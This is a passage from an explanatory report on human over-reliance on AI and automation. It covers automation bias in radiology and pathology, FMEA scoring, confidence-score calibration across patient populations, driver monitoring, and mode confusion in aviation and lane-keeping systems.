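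The missing link matters when the model improves, as with the updated lesion-detection software described earlier. If the error rate falls from 5% to 2% but the share of errors that users accept rises from 20% to 50%, users still accept 100 errors per 10,000 outputs. A version with a 0.5% error rate would make only 50 errors, so it would be safer in this respect even if nobody checked its outputs.

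### Rescoring a published row

In their analysis of a hospital workflow, Mercolli and colleagues give a detection score of 2 to the failure in which faulty AI output leads a physician to misinterpret the data. The experiments allow a rough rescoring, which is not theirs and depends on who is supposed to detect the failure.

If the physician is meant to catch the AI's error, the mammography experiment suggests a miss rate of up to 54.5% for very experienced readers and 80% for inexperienced ones. Both are far above 20%, so the detection score would be 10.

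If the failure is the physician's misinterpretation and a colleague is meant to catch it, the physician's acceptance rate belongs in the occurrence score instead. With a model that is wrong 5% of the time, physicians would accept a wrong output in roughly 3% to 4% of cases, which gives an occurrence score of 9. The detection score then depends on whether the colleague works independently or sees the same model output.

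| Scoring | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 10 | 6 | 2 | 120 |
| Physician is the check | 10 | 6 | 10 | 600 |
| Colleague is the check and works independently | 10 | 9 | 2 | 180 |
| Colleague is the check and relies on the same output | 10 | 9 | 10 | 900 |

The last row is based on the assumption that the colleague would also miss more than 20% of the errors. No experiment here measured that, but it seems plausible for someone who sees both the AI's suggestion and a physician's agreement with it.

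Even the definition of a detection rating of 10 is uncertain. In the preprint, *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), it means that more than 20% of failures go undetected. In the published version, it means that people detect at most 20% of failures. All three groups of radiologists would get a 10 under the preprint's definition, but only the inexperienced group would under the published one, and only narrowly, with a detection rate of 19.8%.

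Mercolli and colleagues recommend measures such as a second signature and more time for interpretation. A clinic that adopts them could then lower the detection score in its next round of analysis. More time may well help. But if the second signer looks at the same output, the clinic could lower the score without catching many more errors.

### What changes the acceptance rate

The researchers made errors common so that they could study them. The AI was wrong in 30% of the main set of mammograms and in 38% of the simulated consultations, and Qazi and colleagues altered half of the second group's suggestions. A product in clinical use should make errors much less often.

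People have less reason to check for errors when errors are rare. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, a user has to check 20 outputs on average to find one error. At 0.5%, the user has to check 200. If each check takes a minute, the time needed to find one error rises from 20 minutes to more than three hours. People could therefore accept wrong outputs more often in practice than in the experiments, though they could also accept them less often, because doctors have a stronger motive to check when the patients are real. An experiment with errors at realistic rates would need thousands of readings.

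*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) includes "experienced reliability" among the factors that affect reliance. The accuracy a user sees is a poor guide to actual reliability when errors are rare or hard to notice. A user who has seen 100 correct outputs in a row can't tell whether the model is wrong once in 100 cases or once in 1,000.

Users may not notice that a model performs poorly. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez describes a later study of 38,455 hospital stays that found the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they could not have worked out these error rates themselves.

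*Expertise and ease of checking.* Non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. People also defer more as an output becomes harder to check. These effects can combine, because a trainee who is unsure what to look for in an image has little to check a suggestion against, whereas a specialist can compare it with what she sees. Users of products intended to help less experienced staff may therefore have the highest acceptance rates.

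*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists high workload, complex tasks and time pressure as conditions that make automation bias more likely. The consultation study was inconclusive about whether the assistant's effect on accuracy changed as doctors saw more patients within two hours. A manufacturer can't control a hospital's workload, but it can at least avoid testing the product only on rested volunteers with plenty of time.

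### Months later

Relying on an aid may also change what people can do without it. Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence of this. Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI at four Polish centres, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI for detecting polyps. The endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after it.

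The difference suggests that the endoscopists had become less watchful or less skilled, but nobody had randomly assigned centres to receive the AI, and the patients or the season could explain some of it. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss lasts. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, found that the literature seldom mentioned loss of skill and had not tracked it systematically over time.

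Even if the whole drop was real, the AI might still be worth having. In a separate trial, AI raised the detection rate during colonoscopy from 40.4% to 54.8%, a gain of 14.4 percentage points. If a clinic's detection rate rose by 14.4 points with the AI and fell by 6 points without it, its overall rate would still rise as long as it used the AI in more than about 30% of colonoscopies. Patients examined when the software is down would still be worse off.

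An FMEA of the software might list "AI unavailable" as a failure, with "endoscopist continues without it" as the control. The Polish result suggests that this control could weaken without any change to the FMEA table. A team could reassess it by measuring endoscopists' unaided performance every few months, though clinics may be reluctant to withhold a useful aid from patients for this.

### Controls on over-reliance

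Physicians in the Pakistani trial had been trained to evaluate AI output critically, but planted errors still misled them. A team therefore can't list a 20-hour course as a control and assume it solves the problem. Training may still have helped, because, as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have done even worse. In an interview with the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggested teaching users how the system reaches its results and making them feel accountable for their decisions, though his experiment tested neither measure.

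General warnings often fail to prevent automation bias. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. A general warning applies equally to every output, so it doesn't help the user decide which ones to doubt.

More specific warnings can also fail. In their test of automatically generated radiotherapy plans, Court and colleagues added "NonStandardMargin" to the names of some on-screen outlines. The physicists caught no more of the margin errors than before. Court and colleagues think the physicists may not have expected to find that information in a name. A user's data entry caused these errors, but the lesson about labels probably applies to model errors too. The team now plans to set default margins for each clinic and alert users when they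 change one.

*Explanations.* In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 20 cases to each of 101 US radiologists. One group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

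| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over working alone | Radiologists who gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| List of five (first diagnosis) | 65% | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was itself correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

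Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the model's reasoning helps physicians identify and correct its errors. Their figures only weakly support this. Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning repeated the model's wrong diagnoses about as often as those shown almost no explanation. Some of their advantage came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often in that format. When the researchers looked only at cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the benefit of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.

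The more worrying result is that users of the list of five repeated the model's wrong first choice most often. Doctors are used to considering several possible diagnoses, so a design team could easily choose this format as a safeguard. The comparison is imperfect because the formats were wrong on different numbers of cases, and some of those cases may have misled radiologists even without the model. Still, a team that listed "shows alternatives" as a control would have good reason to test it first.

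The mammography aid in the earlier sections hides its suggested category until the radiologist has entered her own. She has to look at the image before she knows the software's answer, so this should help most with attention. She can still change her mind after seeing the suggestion. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a diagnostic system in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for the computer's wrong one in 6% of cases.

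In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues tested 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with AI assistance. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and found it less useful. Requiring a provisional answer first may therefore reduce reliance on the AI in general without making users much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The control is still worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one, as it might when the software suggests "benign".

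All these controls act on the user. A more accurate model, or a lower operating point that leaves fewer tumours unmarked, reduces the number of errors users have to catch. The team still has to measure what users do with the new version.

### Drivers

A driver who relies too much on a lane-keeping system accepts its errors by doing nothing.

In March 2018, a Tesla using the company's Autopilot system steered out of its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit a highway barrier at about 70 miles per hour, killing the driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2020 that he had not responded because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too much on Autopilot. It also blamed the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver's attention. The driver had told his family that the car tended to steer towards that spot, but knowing this did not keep him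 watching the road.

Field studies suggest that this kind of reliance grows with use. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to follow 20 drivers for four weeks. By the end, the ten drivers whose cars could keep themselves in their lane were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using the system as they had been at the start.

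Driver monitoring measures the user's attention while the machine is working, which most reading aids do not do. Older systems check for hands on the steering wheel, and newer ones use a camera to detect where the driver is looking. If the driver looks away for too long, the car can sound an alarm and eventually slow down. This could directly reduce the chance that the driver misses an error.

Drivers adapt to the monitoring too. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people who were new to Autopilot drove more than 12,000 miles with it and triggered nearly 3,900 attention warnings. They soon learned to respond before the warnings escalated, but they also spent more of the time around each warning looking away or doing other things, which suggests that some had learned how much inattention the system allowed. A camera is harder to fool than a sensor in the steering wheel, but it can't show whether a driver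 who is watching the road is ready to take over. Also in 2024, the IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partly automated driving systems and gave 11 a rating of poor.

An analyst who lists "driver monitoring" as a control should say what it measures, how quickly it reacts and how drivers behave after using it for a month.

### What to write beside the row

PSQH's patient safety article *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* recommends FMEA as one way to find weaknesses related to automation bias. The method suits that purpose because a user accepting an output of "benign" for a malignant tumour is a clear event with a clear harm, and writing it down makes the team choose a control and a test.

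The FMEA row can't show that the event depends on the model. If the manufacturer halves the error rate or the hospital doubles the radiologist's workload, the risk changes but the wording of the row remains correct. Next to the row, a team could record the model version, its error rate at the chosen operating point, the share of wrong outputs that users accepted, who those users were and how long they had used the product. If any of these changed, the team would know to measure the acceptance rate again.

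## Misread confidence scores

Designers add confidence scores to help users decide which outputs to doubt, something a general warning can't do. If the software scores one finding 0.95 and another 0.55, a radiologist can spend more time on the doubtful one. But a score can mislead her in at least four ways:

- **Misunderstanding:** The score is sound, but the user takes it to mean something else. The plant operator who read an anomaly score of 0.87 as an 87% chance of a fault made this mistake.
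- **Miscalibration:** The score is supposed to be a probability, but it is too high or too low. Outputs scored 0.9 might be right only 70% of the time.
- **Wrong population:** The score was accurate for the cases the developer checked, but the user sees a different mix of cases.
- **Poor weighing:** The user reads an accurate score correctly and gives it too much or too little weight.

Only misunderstanding the score is clearly a use error. If the score is miscalibrated or applied to the wrong population, a user can read it exactly as the manual explains and still be misled. Whether weighing the score poorly is a use error is debatable, because a radiologist who dismisses an area with a 1% chance of cancer may have made a sensible decision that turned out badly.

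### What calibration means

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the event occurs. If S is the score for an area on a mammogram and Y = 1 means that the area is cancer, then for every score s:

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s

Of all the areas that score 0.9, 90% should be cancer, and of those that score 0.2, 20% should be.

Developers rarely have enough cases to check every possible score, so they sort the outputs into bins of similar scores. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, give the usual summary, the expected calibration error (ECE):

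ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of outputs, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of them that were right and conf(Bₘ) is their average score. Suppose a model scores 600 outputs at about 0.9, and 70% of them are right, and scores 400 outputs at about 0.6, and 60% of them are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. All the calibration error is in the high scores, which users are most likely to trust, but the ECE doesn't show this because it is an average. The maximum calibration error, which is the gap in the worst bin, is 0.2 and is probably more useful to a safety analyst.

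Miscalibration is often easy to fix. Nizri and colleagues trained a network to forecast rain, then corrected its confidence scores with a standard method that kept them in the same order. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.089 to 0.008, while the share of correct forecasts barely changed (79.5% and 79.7%).

A confidence score can be calibrated and still not be useful. If a model is right 70% of the time and scores every output 0.7, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which outputs are wrong. The model lacks what *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls "metacognitive sensitivity", the tendency to give right answers higher scores than wrong ones.

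Some confidence scores measure something other than the probability of being right. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) tested software that grades biopsies from the larynx. Its confidence score is the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely grades, shown as a percentage. If the software gave carcinoma a probability of 55% and the next most likely grade 40%, the score would be 15%. A pathologist could easily read this as a 15% chance that "carcinoma" was right.

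### The same score in another population

Suppose the developer of the mammography aid calibrates its score on a collection of areas, half of which are cancer. Among those that score 0.9, there are nine cancers for every harmless area, so the odds of cancer are 9 to 1. A hospital then uses the aid for screening, where only 1% of the areas it scores are cancer. If all else is equal, Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

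new odds = odds from the score × (odds of cancer in the new population ÷ odds in the old one)

new odds = 9 × (1/99 ÷ 1) ≈ 0.09

Odds of 0.09 correspond to a probability of about 8%. The radiologist sees 0.9 in both cases.

The chance that an area with a given score is cancer depends on how common cancer is among the areas scored. Suppose 18% of cancers and 2% of harmless areas score about 0.9. In a collection of 10,000 areas, half of them cancer, 900 cancers and 100 harmless areas get this score, so 90% of the areas with this score are cancer. If 10,000 areas from screening include only 100 cancers, 18 cancers and 198 harmless areas get this score, so only 8% are cancer.

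| Score, calibrated where half the areas are cancer | Chance of cancer where 10% are | Chance of cancer where 1% are |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% |

"All else equal" means that cancers get the same spread of scores in both populations, and so do harmless areas. But tumours found at screening may be smaller and score lower than those in the developer's collection. The formula therefore gives only a first estimate, and the hospital needs its own cases with known outcomes to improve it.

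The operating point can hide the problem completely, because many users see only an outline or an alert, which looks the same whether the score barely passed the threshold or was close to 1. In this example, a lead radiologist who wanted every outlined area to have at least a 50% chance of cancer would have to set the operating point at 0.99 for screening. A setting of 0.5 would outline areas with a chance as low as 1%.

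The same change can be hidden by verbal labels, as an experiment on baggage screening shows. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) simulated a detector that labelled each bag "Danger", "Warning", "Possible safe" or "Safe". Forbidden items were in 30% of the bags. The first three columns below show Zhou's settings for a detector that is right 90% of the time. The last two are calculated from these settings, assuming the detector works equally well when only 1% of bags contain a forbidden item.

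| Message | Bags with an item, per 100 bags | Bags without one | Share with an item | Share if 1% of all bags have one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 24 | 3 | 89% | 16% |
| Warning | 3 | 4 | 43% | 2% |
| Possible safe | 2 | 7 | 22% | 0.7% |
| Safe | 1 | 56 | 2% | Under 0.1% |

The detector would still be right about 90% of the time, so a "90% reliable" sign would remain true. But five out of six "Danger" messages would be false alarms, and the screener would have no reason to suspect this from the word or its colour.

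People can also misunderstand the threshold. In *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, patients discussed a tool that recommended a mental-health referral when the predicted risk of depression exceeded 30%. One patient had assumed preventive treatment would start at 75 or 80. A risk of 32% looks low on a scale that runs to 100, although it may be several times the average.

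### What people take words and numbers to mean

A user can understand a display without knowing its vocabulary. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewers defined "confidence" and "uncertainty" for clinicians, who often mixed up the two terms afterwards. The same clinicians correctly read both from a plot, describing a wide spread as the model being "unsure". A comprehension test that asked for definitions would have failed people who could use the display. A better test would ask users to interpret the plot for a specific patient.

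People interpret verbal confidence phrases differently depending on the context. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews experiments in which people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event was common or its consequences were severe. So "possible cancer" may sound more probable than "possible cyst", even if the designer meant the same percentage. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) lists five expressions that people interpret fairly consistently: "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A designer who wants to use words could keep to these and print the percentage next to them.

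*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) notes that numbers are more precise than words, but this is an advantage only if the numbers are right. When a language model states its own certainty, a number can be less reliable than words. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have expressed uncertainty. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words and in 80% when it chose a number on a scale.

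*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found a similar problem on a difficult multiple-choice exam. The models were right 16% to 29% of the time, yet their stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. These models were weak at the task, which left room for such a large gap. A model that is right 90% of the time can't overstate its accuracy by more than 10 points on average, though it may still state 99% confidence in answers it gets wrong.

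### Whether users notice a miscalibrated score

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs. Each person chose one of three cities, saw an AI's suggestion with its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence differed between groups.

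| Average confidence shown | Participants who noticed it was too high or too low | Suggestions adopted | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (accurate) | Not applicable | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 11 of 42 | 70% | 7.2 points |
| 60% (too low) | 12 of 42 | 40% | 6.5 points |

When the average confidence score was off by 10 points, participants lost roughly 40% of the AI's benefit, and most of them thought the scores were about right. Participants also trusted the AI about as much as people who saw accurate scores did.

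Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with another 126 people, this time telling them whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and giving them feedback on their answers during practice. About three-quarters now recognised the problem. However, participants also lost trust in the AI's suggestions, which were as good as before, and rejected more of the correct ones. Their final results did not improve significantly.

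People can do better with plenty of feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an AI's answers with confidence scores and asked them to judge whether each answer was right. They found out immediately after each of 50 judgements. With an overconfident AI, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten judgements to 87% in the last ten. With an underconfident one, it rose from 62% to 88%. The hardest condition used an AI whose high scores meant it was probably wrong, and 44% of the participants in that condition failed to learn the pattern.

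Li and Steyvers describe this learning with an equation. If c is the displayed score and v is the user's estimate of the chance that the AI is right, then:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

The number b measures the user's general trust in the AI, and w measures how strongly the user responds to changes in the score. People who saw the overconfident AI lowered b from 0.62 to −1.9. Correcting a score for a new population requires the same kind of adjustment. In the mammography example, the right values are w = 1 and b = −4.6 (the logarithm of 1/99), so in principle a radiologist could learn the correction from experience.

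A radiologist would have to learn how to interpret the scores under much worse conditions than the participants in the experiment. Their scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect judge could have been correct 97% of the time, and they received feedback on every answer. A radiologist usually gets a biopsy result for the areas she finds suspicious, but may hear nothing for years about the ones she dismisses. She could learn fairly quickly that high scores are too high, but would take far longer to learn that low scores are too low, which is the more dangerous mistake.

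### Accurate scores that people weigh badly

Better calibration may change users' decisions very little. Nizri and colleagues tested this with 150 people who used rain forecasts to decide whether to cancel an outdoor activity and 175 who used repayment predictions to decide on loans. Calibrating the model's scores barely changed how closely people's decisions followed them and did not significantly change people's trust. However, the original scores were off by only 6 to 9 percentage points on average, which would be hard to notice in 20 decisions.

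Nizri and colleagues also tried a correction based on prospect theory, in which people tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If people respond to a stated 90% as though it were 80%, the designer can display 90% when the true figure is 80%. With this correction, people's decisions followed the predictions more closely, but the experiment didn't establish whether the decisions were better. The method also deliberately miscalibrates the score, which is a drawback in medicine because a doctor may take the false probability literally or copy it into a letter to a colleague.

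Nizri and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which exaggerated confidence scores improved people's accuracy, presumably because participants had been giving good advice too little weight. In the city-photograph experiment, exaggeration reduced accuracy. A designer would have to know whether users rely on the advice too little or too much, which can differ between a trainee and a specialist using the same screen.

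Telling people an AI's overall accuracy doesn't guarantee that they will use its advice well. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. Their own accuracy was 37.0% before they saw its answers and 49.8% afterwards. Explanations made them more confident but no more accurate (48.8%). The participants probably rejected a lot of good advice, although the AI may have been less than 76% accurate on these questions, and the reported statistics imply only about 27 participants.

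*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a larger experiment, with about 208 people, in which participants were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high. The difference was small (0.2 to 0.4 points on a 7-point scale) and may partly reflect easier questions, since a question that is easy for the model may also be easy for people. Explaining the AI's uncertainty had no measurable effect on participants' confidence or on how much they said they relied on the AI.

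The evidence that more detailed alerts improve performance is mixed. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, gave people a 93% reliable aid for judging whether an image had more blue or orange dots. People performed about equally well whether the aid gave only its answer or also showed the strength of the evidence. In both cases, they performed well below what they could have achieved by combining their own judgement with the aid's in the best way.

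Zhou's baggage experiment compared the four coloured messages with a simple "Danger" or "Safe" alarm. When the detector was 70% or 80% reliable, results did not differ significantly. At 90%, people did worse with the four messages than with the simple alarm, and worse than the detector would have done alone. If they made misses and false alarms at equal rates, they would have been correct about 83% of the time, compared with 90% for the detector and 92% for people with the simple alarm. Only six people tested each level of reliability, so this is a reason to test graded alerts rather than avoid them.

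*Ignored warnings.* The experiment on laryngeal biopsies comes closest to clinical work. Eight pathologists each graded 115 slides with and without the software, at least two weeks apart. The software showed its suggestion, a confidence percentage and a label of "high" or "low" confidence. Overall, the pathologists recognised 88.8% of carcinomas with the software and 82.7% without it.

The pathologists also missed a carcinoma 19 times when the software had missed it too. All 19 misses involved the same six slides, and the software had labelled its confidence as low on each. In five of these readings, the pathologists had found the cancer when working without the software. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues conclude that less experienced pathologists had not taken the confidence score into account, despite a video tutorial and a written guide. They suggest a pop-up alert for low scores.

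A pop-up would help if the pathologists had overlooked the label. It would help much less if they had seen the label but misunderstood it, or had understood it and trusted the suggestion anyway. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers recorded diagnoses but not what the pathologists noticed or thought. Inexperience probably matters too. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists rated their confidence in the AI's wrong estimates, with a median of 3 for those early in their training and 1 for the more advanced.

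### Four rows and their tests

For the mammography aid, any of the four failures can lead a radiologist to send home a patient who has a tumour. The rows therefore share the same hazardous situation, harm and severity, and differ only in the other columns.

| Failure | User task | Entry in the table | Risk control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | Interpret the score | Takes a suspicion score of 0.01 as a 1% chance of cancer | Show the share of similar areas that proved to be cancer | Open question about what the figure means |
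| Miscalibration | Interpret the score | Correctly reads "1%" when 10% of such areas are cancer | Recalibrate the model | Compare scores with outcomes in cases not used for calibration |
| Wrong population | Install the aid | Uses the developer's calibration for a different mix of patients | Recalibrate on local cases and hide percentages until then | Compare scores with outcomes at this hospital |
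| Poor weighing | Decide whether to call the patient back | Correctly reads "10%" and sends the patient home | Agree in advance on the percentage that calls for more tests | Simulated reading session with and without the figure |

A comprehension question can detect misunderstanding because the right answer depends only on what the display is supposed to mean. It can give false reassurance about miscalibration. A radiologist who says that "1%" means one cancer in 100 such areas passes the test even if the figure is wrong, and the better she understands the display, the more it will mislead her.

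Only data on the model can reveal that error. If 10 of 100 areas marked "1%" prove to be cancer, that is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the team has to follow up areas that radiologists dismissed as well as those they sent for biopsy. Otherwise, it will mostly be checking the score on areas that radiologists found suspicious.

In the row for the wrong population, the lead radiologist makes the use error at installation, possibly years before the harm. She can avoid it only if the manufacturer states what share of the calibration cases were cancer, so that she can compare it with the share among the hospital's patients. If the manufacturer doesn't, the row describes missing information, which the FDA asks manufacturers to treat as a risk, and blaming her would be unfair. The hospital also has to repeat the comparison when its patients change, for example after it starts inviting younger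 women for screening.

An observer can't test for poor weighing until the hospital has decided what percentage justifies more tests. Without that threshold, the observer has no basis for marking "sent home at 10%" as an error. Writing the threshold down is also a useful control, because it removes a judgement that radiologists would otherwise make differently.

### When the score is the safeguard

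A team looking for a way to stop radiologists from accepting wrong suggestions might well write "displays confidence score" in the column for risk controls. The score then becomes part of the user interface, with use errors of its own:

- The radiologist looks less carefully when the score is high.
- She overlooks or ignores a low score.
- She follows suggestions in proportion to their scores.
- She becomes more or less sure of her own judgement because of the score.

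Confidence scores are displayed partly so that users can check high-scoring outputs less carefully, so the team can't simply forbid this. Suppose a model gives high scores to 900 outputs, 10 of which are wrong, and low scores to another 100, 20 of which are wrong. Without scores, users catch half of the 30 errors and miss 15. With scores, they might catch 15 of the 20 low-scoring errors but only 2 of the 10 high-scoring ones, and miss 13. If they caught only 12 of the low-scoring errors, they would miss 16, slightly more than without the safeguard. A user test therefore has to include wrong outputs with high scores, even though a good model produces few of them.

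Trust and speed are poor evidence that the safeguard works. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that software had drawn on spinal scans. When they could see the software's uncertainty, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. They may have been checking the right places more efficiently, or the display may have made them less careful. Only a count of the errors they caught could distinguish these explanations.

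Users who follow suggestions in proportion to their confidence scores are probability matching, and displaying a score for each case encourages them to do this case by case. If yes-or-no suggestions have a calibrated score of 0.7, a user with no other information who follows them 70% of the time would be right 58% of the time, compared with 70% for a user who always follows them.

This error lowers accuracy less when users have some skill of their own and the aid is very reliable. Bartlett and McCarley model a user who follows the aid with a probability equal to its reliability and otherwise relies on her own judgement. With a 93% reliable aid and a user who is right 80% of the time alone, the model predicts about 92% accuracy, only slightly below the aid's. The error is also hard to see in a user test, because each rejection looks like independent thinking. An observer has to compare many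 decisions at each score to tell whether the user rejected mainly the wrong suggestions.

*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence in their own answers moves towards the confidence an AI displays. This helps an overconfident user when the AI shows less confidence than she has, but makes her even more overconfident when it shows more. A high confidence score on one image could therefore weaken the doubt that would have made her ask a colleague.

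Training can cause the same problem. *In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues, 2020) compared seven ways of displaying an image classifier's uncertainty, from no information to detailed plots. People who had practised only on images with high confidence scores later corrected fewer of the classifier's labels and trusted it more. The practice images seemed to matter more than the display. A sales demonstration or training session that shows mostly clear-cut cases could undo some of the benefit of a well-designed score.

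A team could also have the software automatically send every low-scoring case to a second reader who doesn't see the suggestion. Under ISO 14971, this measure would rank above displaying the score, because it doesn't rely on anyone noticing or interpreting the score. It would still depend on the score being calibrated for the hospital's own patients, and errors with high scores would never reach the second reader.

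## Mode confusion

A user with mode confusion is wrong about which state the system is in, and may be relying on an output that has stopped. The driver at the roadworks in the first section, for example, sees no reason to take over because he thinks the car is still steering. Misreading a confidence score is a different error, which gives the user a wrong idea of how good an output is.

### Pilots and flight modes

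Most of the theory comes from aviation. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied how airline pilots use the flight management system, a computer that can fly an aircraft from take-off to landing. The system gave pilots at least five ways to change altitude. Each suited different circumstances, but the pilot had to know how each one behaved and keep track of which was active.

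A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the machine's current one. Psychologists first developed the idea for simple devices such as word processors, which change mode only when the user does something. An aircraft's automation can also change mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude or to prevent an unsafe manoeuvre, so the pilot can go wrong by doing nothing. Sarter and Woods used the term "mode awareness" for the ability to track and anticipate these changes.

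Sarter and Woods give the 1990 crash of an airliner at Bangalore as an example. The pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had entered earlier. Within that range, the selection also switched the autopilot to "open descent", a mode in which the engines go to idle. They infer that the pilot didn't know he was within the range, so he had no reason to check the mode display. The crew discovered the problem 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover.

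Sarter and Woods also tested 20 airline pilots in a simulator. During an aborted take-off, 65% did not realise that the autothrottle was still controlling engine power. Only four pilots managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of them was just following standard procedure. Sarter and Woods chose difficult moments on purpose, so these figures don't show how often pilots lose track of the active mode on ordinary flights. Some of the pilots who made the mistake could describe the active modes correctly afterwards, so they would probably have passed a knowledge task of the kind the FDA recommends.

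*Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, lists six design features that make mode confusion more likely. Co-author Nancy Leveson had identified them in earlier work. This report adds the examples from cars.

| Design feature | Imagined example in a car |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | The same symbol means "standby" and "active" |
| Inconsistent behaviour | Braking switches off lane-keeping on motorways but not on other roads |
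| Indirect mode change | Steering stops when the lane markings vanish |
| Lack of feedback | A symbol changes colour without a sound |
| Limits on the operator's authority | The car overrides the driver's steering |
| Unintended side effect | Changing the set speed also switches on lane-keeping |

Rodriguez and colleagues found two of these features, an indirect mode change and poor feedback, in an invented flight management system loosely based on the MD-11 airliner's. If the aircraft descends too fast, the automation levels it off until it slows down. The pilot sees a message about the speed limit, but the mode display doesn't change, so nothing indicates that the descent has stopped.

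The system is also inconsistent. When the aircraft is more than 5 knots too fast, an "add drag" message appears and the pilot has to apply the speed brakes. When it is more than 5 knots too slow, a "reduce drag" message appears, but the pilot doesn't have to do anything because the automation will add thrust if the speed keeps falling.

Leveson's group had first tried to find such flaws by examining a precise description of the software. They concluded that they also needed a simple description of what the user expects the software to do. Leveson later gave the user's expectations a similar role in System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method.

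### A lane-keeping system and its driver

An invented example shows why both descriptions are necessary. A lane-keeping system has three states: off, standby and active, and it steers only when active. The driver's mental model has the same three states but lacks one transition.

| Event | Lane-keeping system | Driver's mental model |
|---|---|---|
| Driver presses the button while the system is off | Off → standby | Off → standby |
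| Camera finds lane markings | Standby → active | Standby → active |
| Camera loses lane markings | Active → standby | No change |
| Driver presses the button again | Standby or active → off | Standby or active → off |

An analyst can run these two machines side by side. If s is the system's state, d is the state the driver believes it is in, and e is an event, each step is:

(s, d) → (δ(s, e), μ(d, e))

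Here δ stands for the system's transitions and μ for those in the driver's mental model. The safety condition is that whenever d is "active", s is "active" too. Starting with both machines off, three events are enough to break it:

1. The driver presses the button: (standby, standby).
2. The camera finds the markings: (active, active).
3. The camera loses the markings: (standby, active).

Each machine has three states, so there are nine possible pairs, but only four are reachable: the three in which the machines agree and the dangerous one. If the markings reappear, the pair returns to (active, active). A driver could therefore pass through the dangerous state many times, over short gaps in the paint, without the car drifting far enough for him to discover the mismatch.

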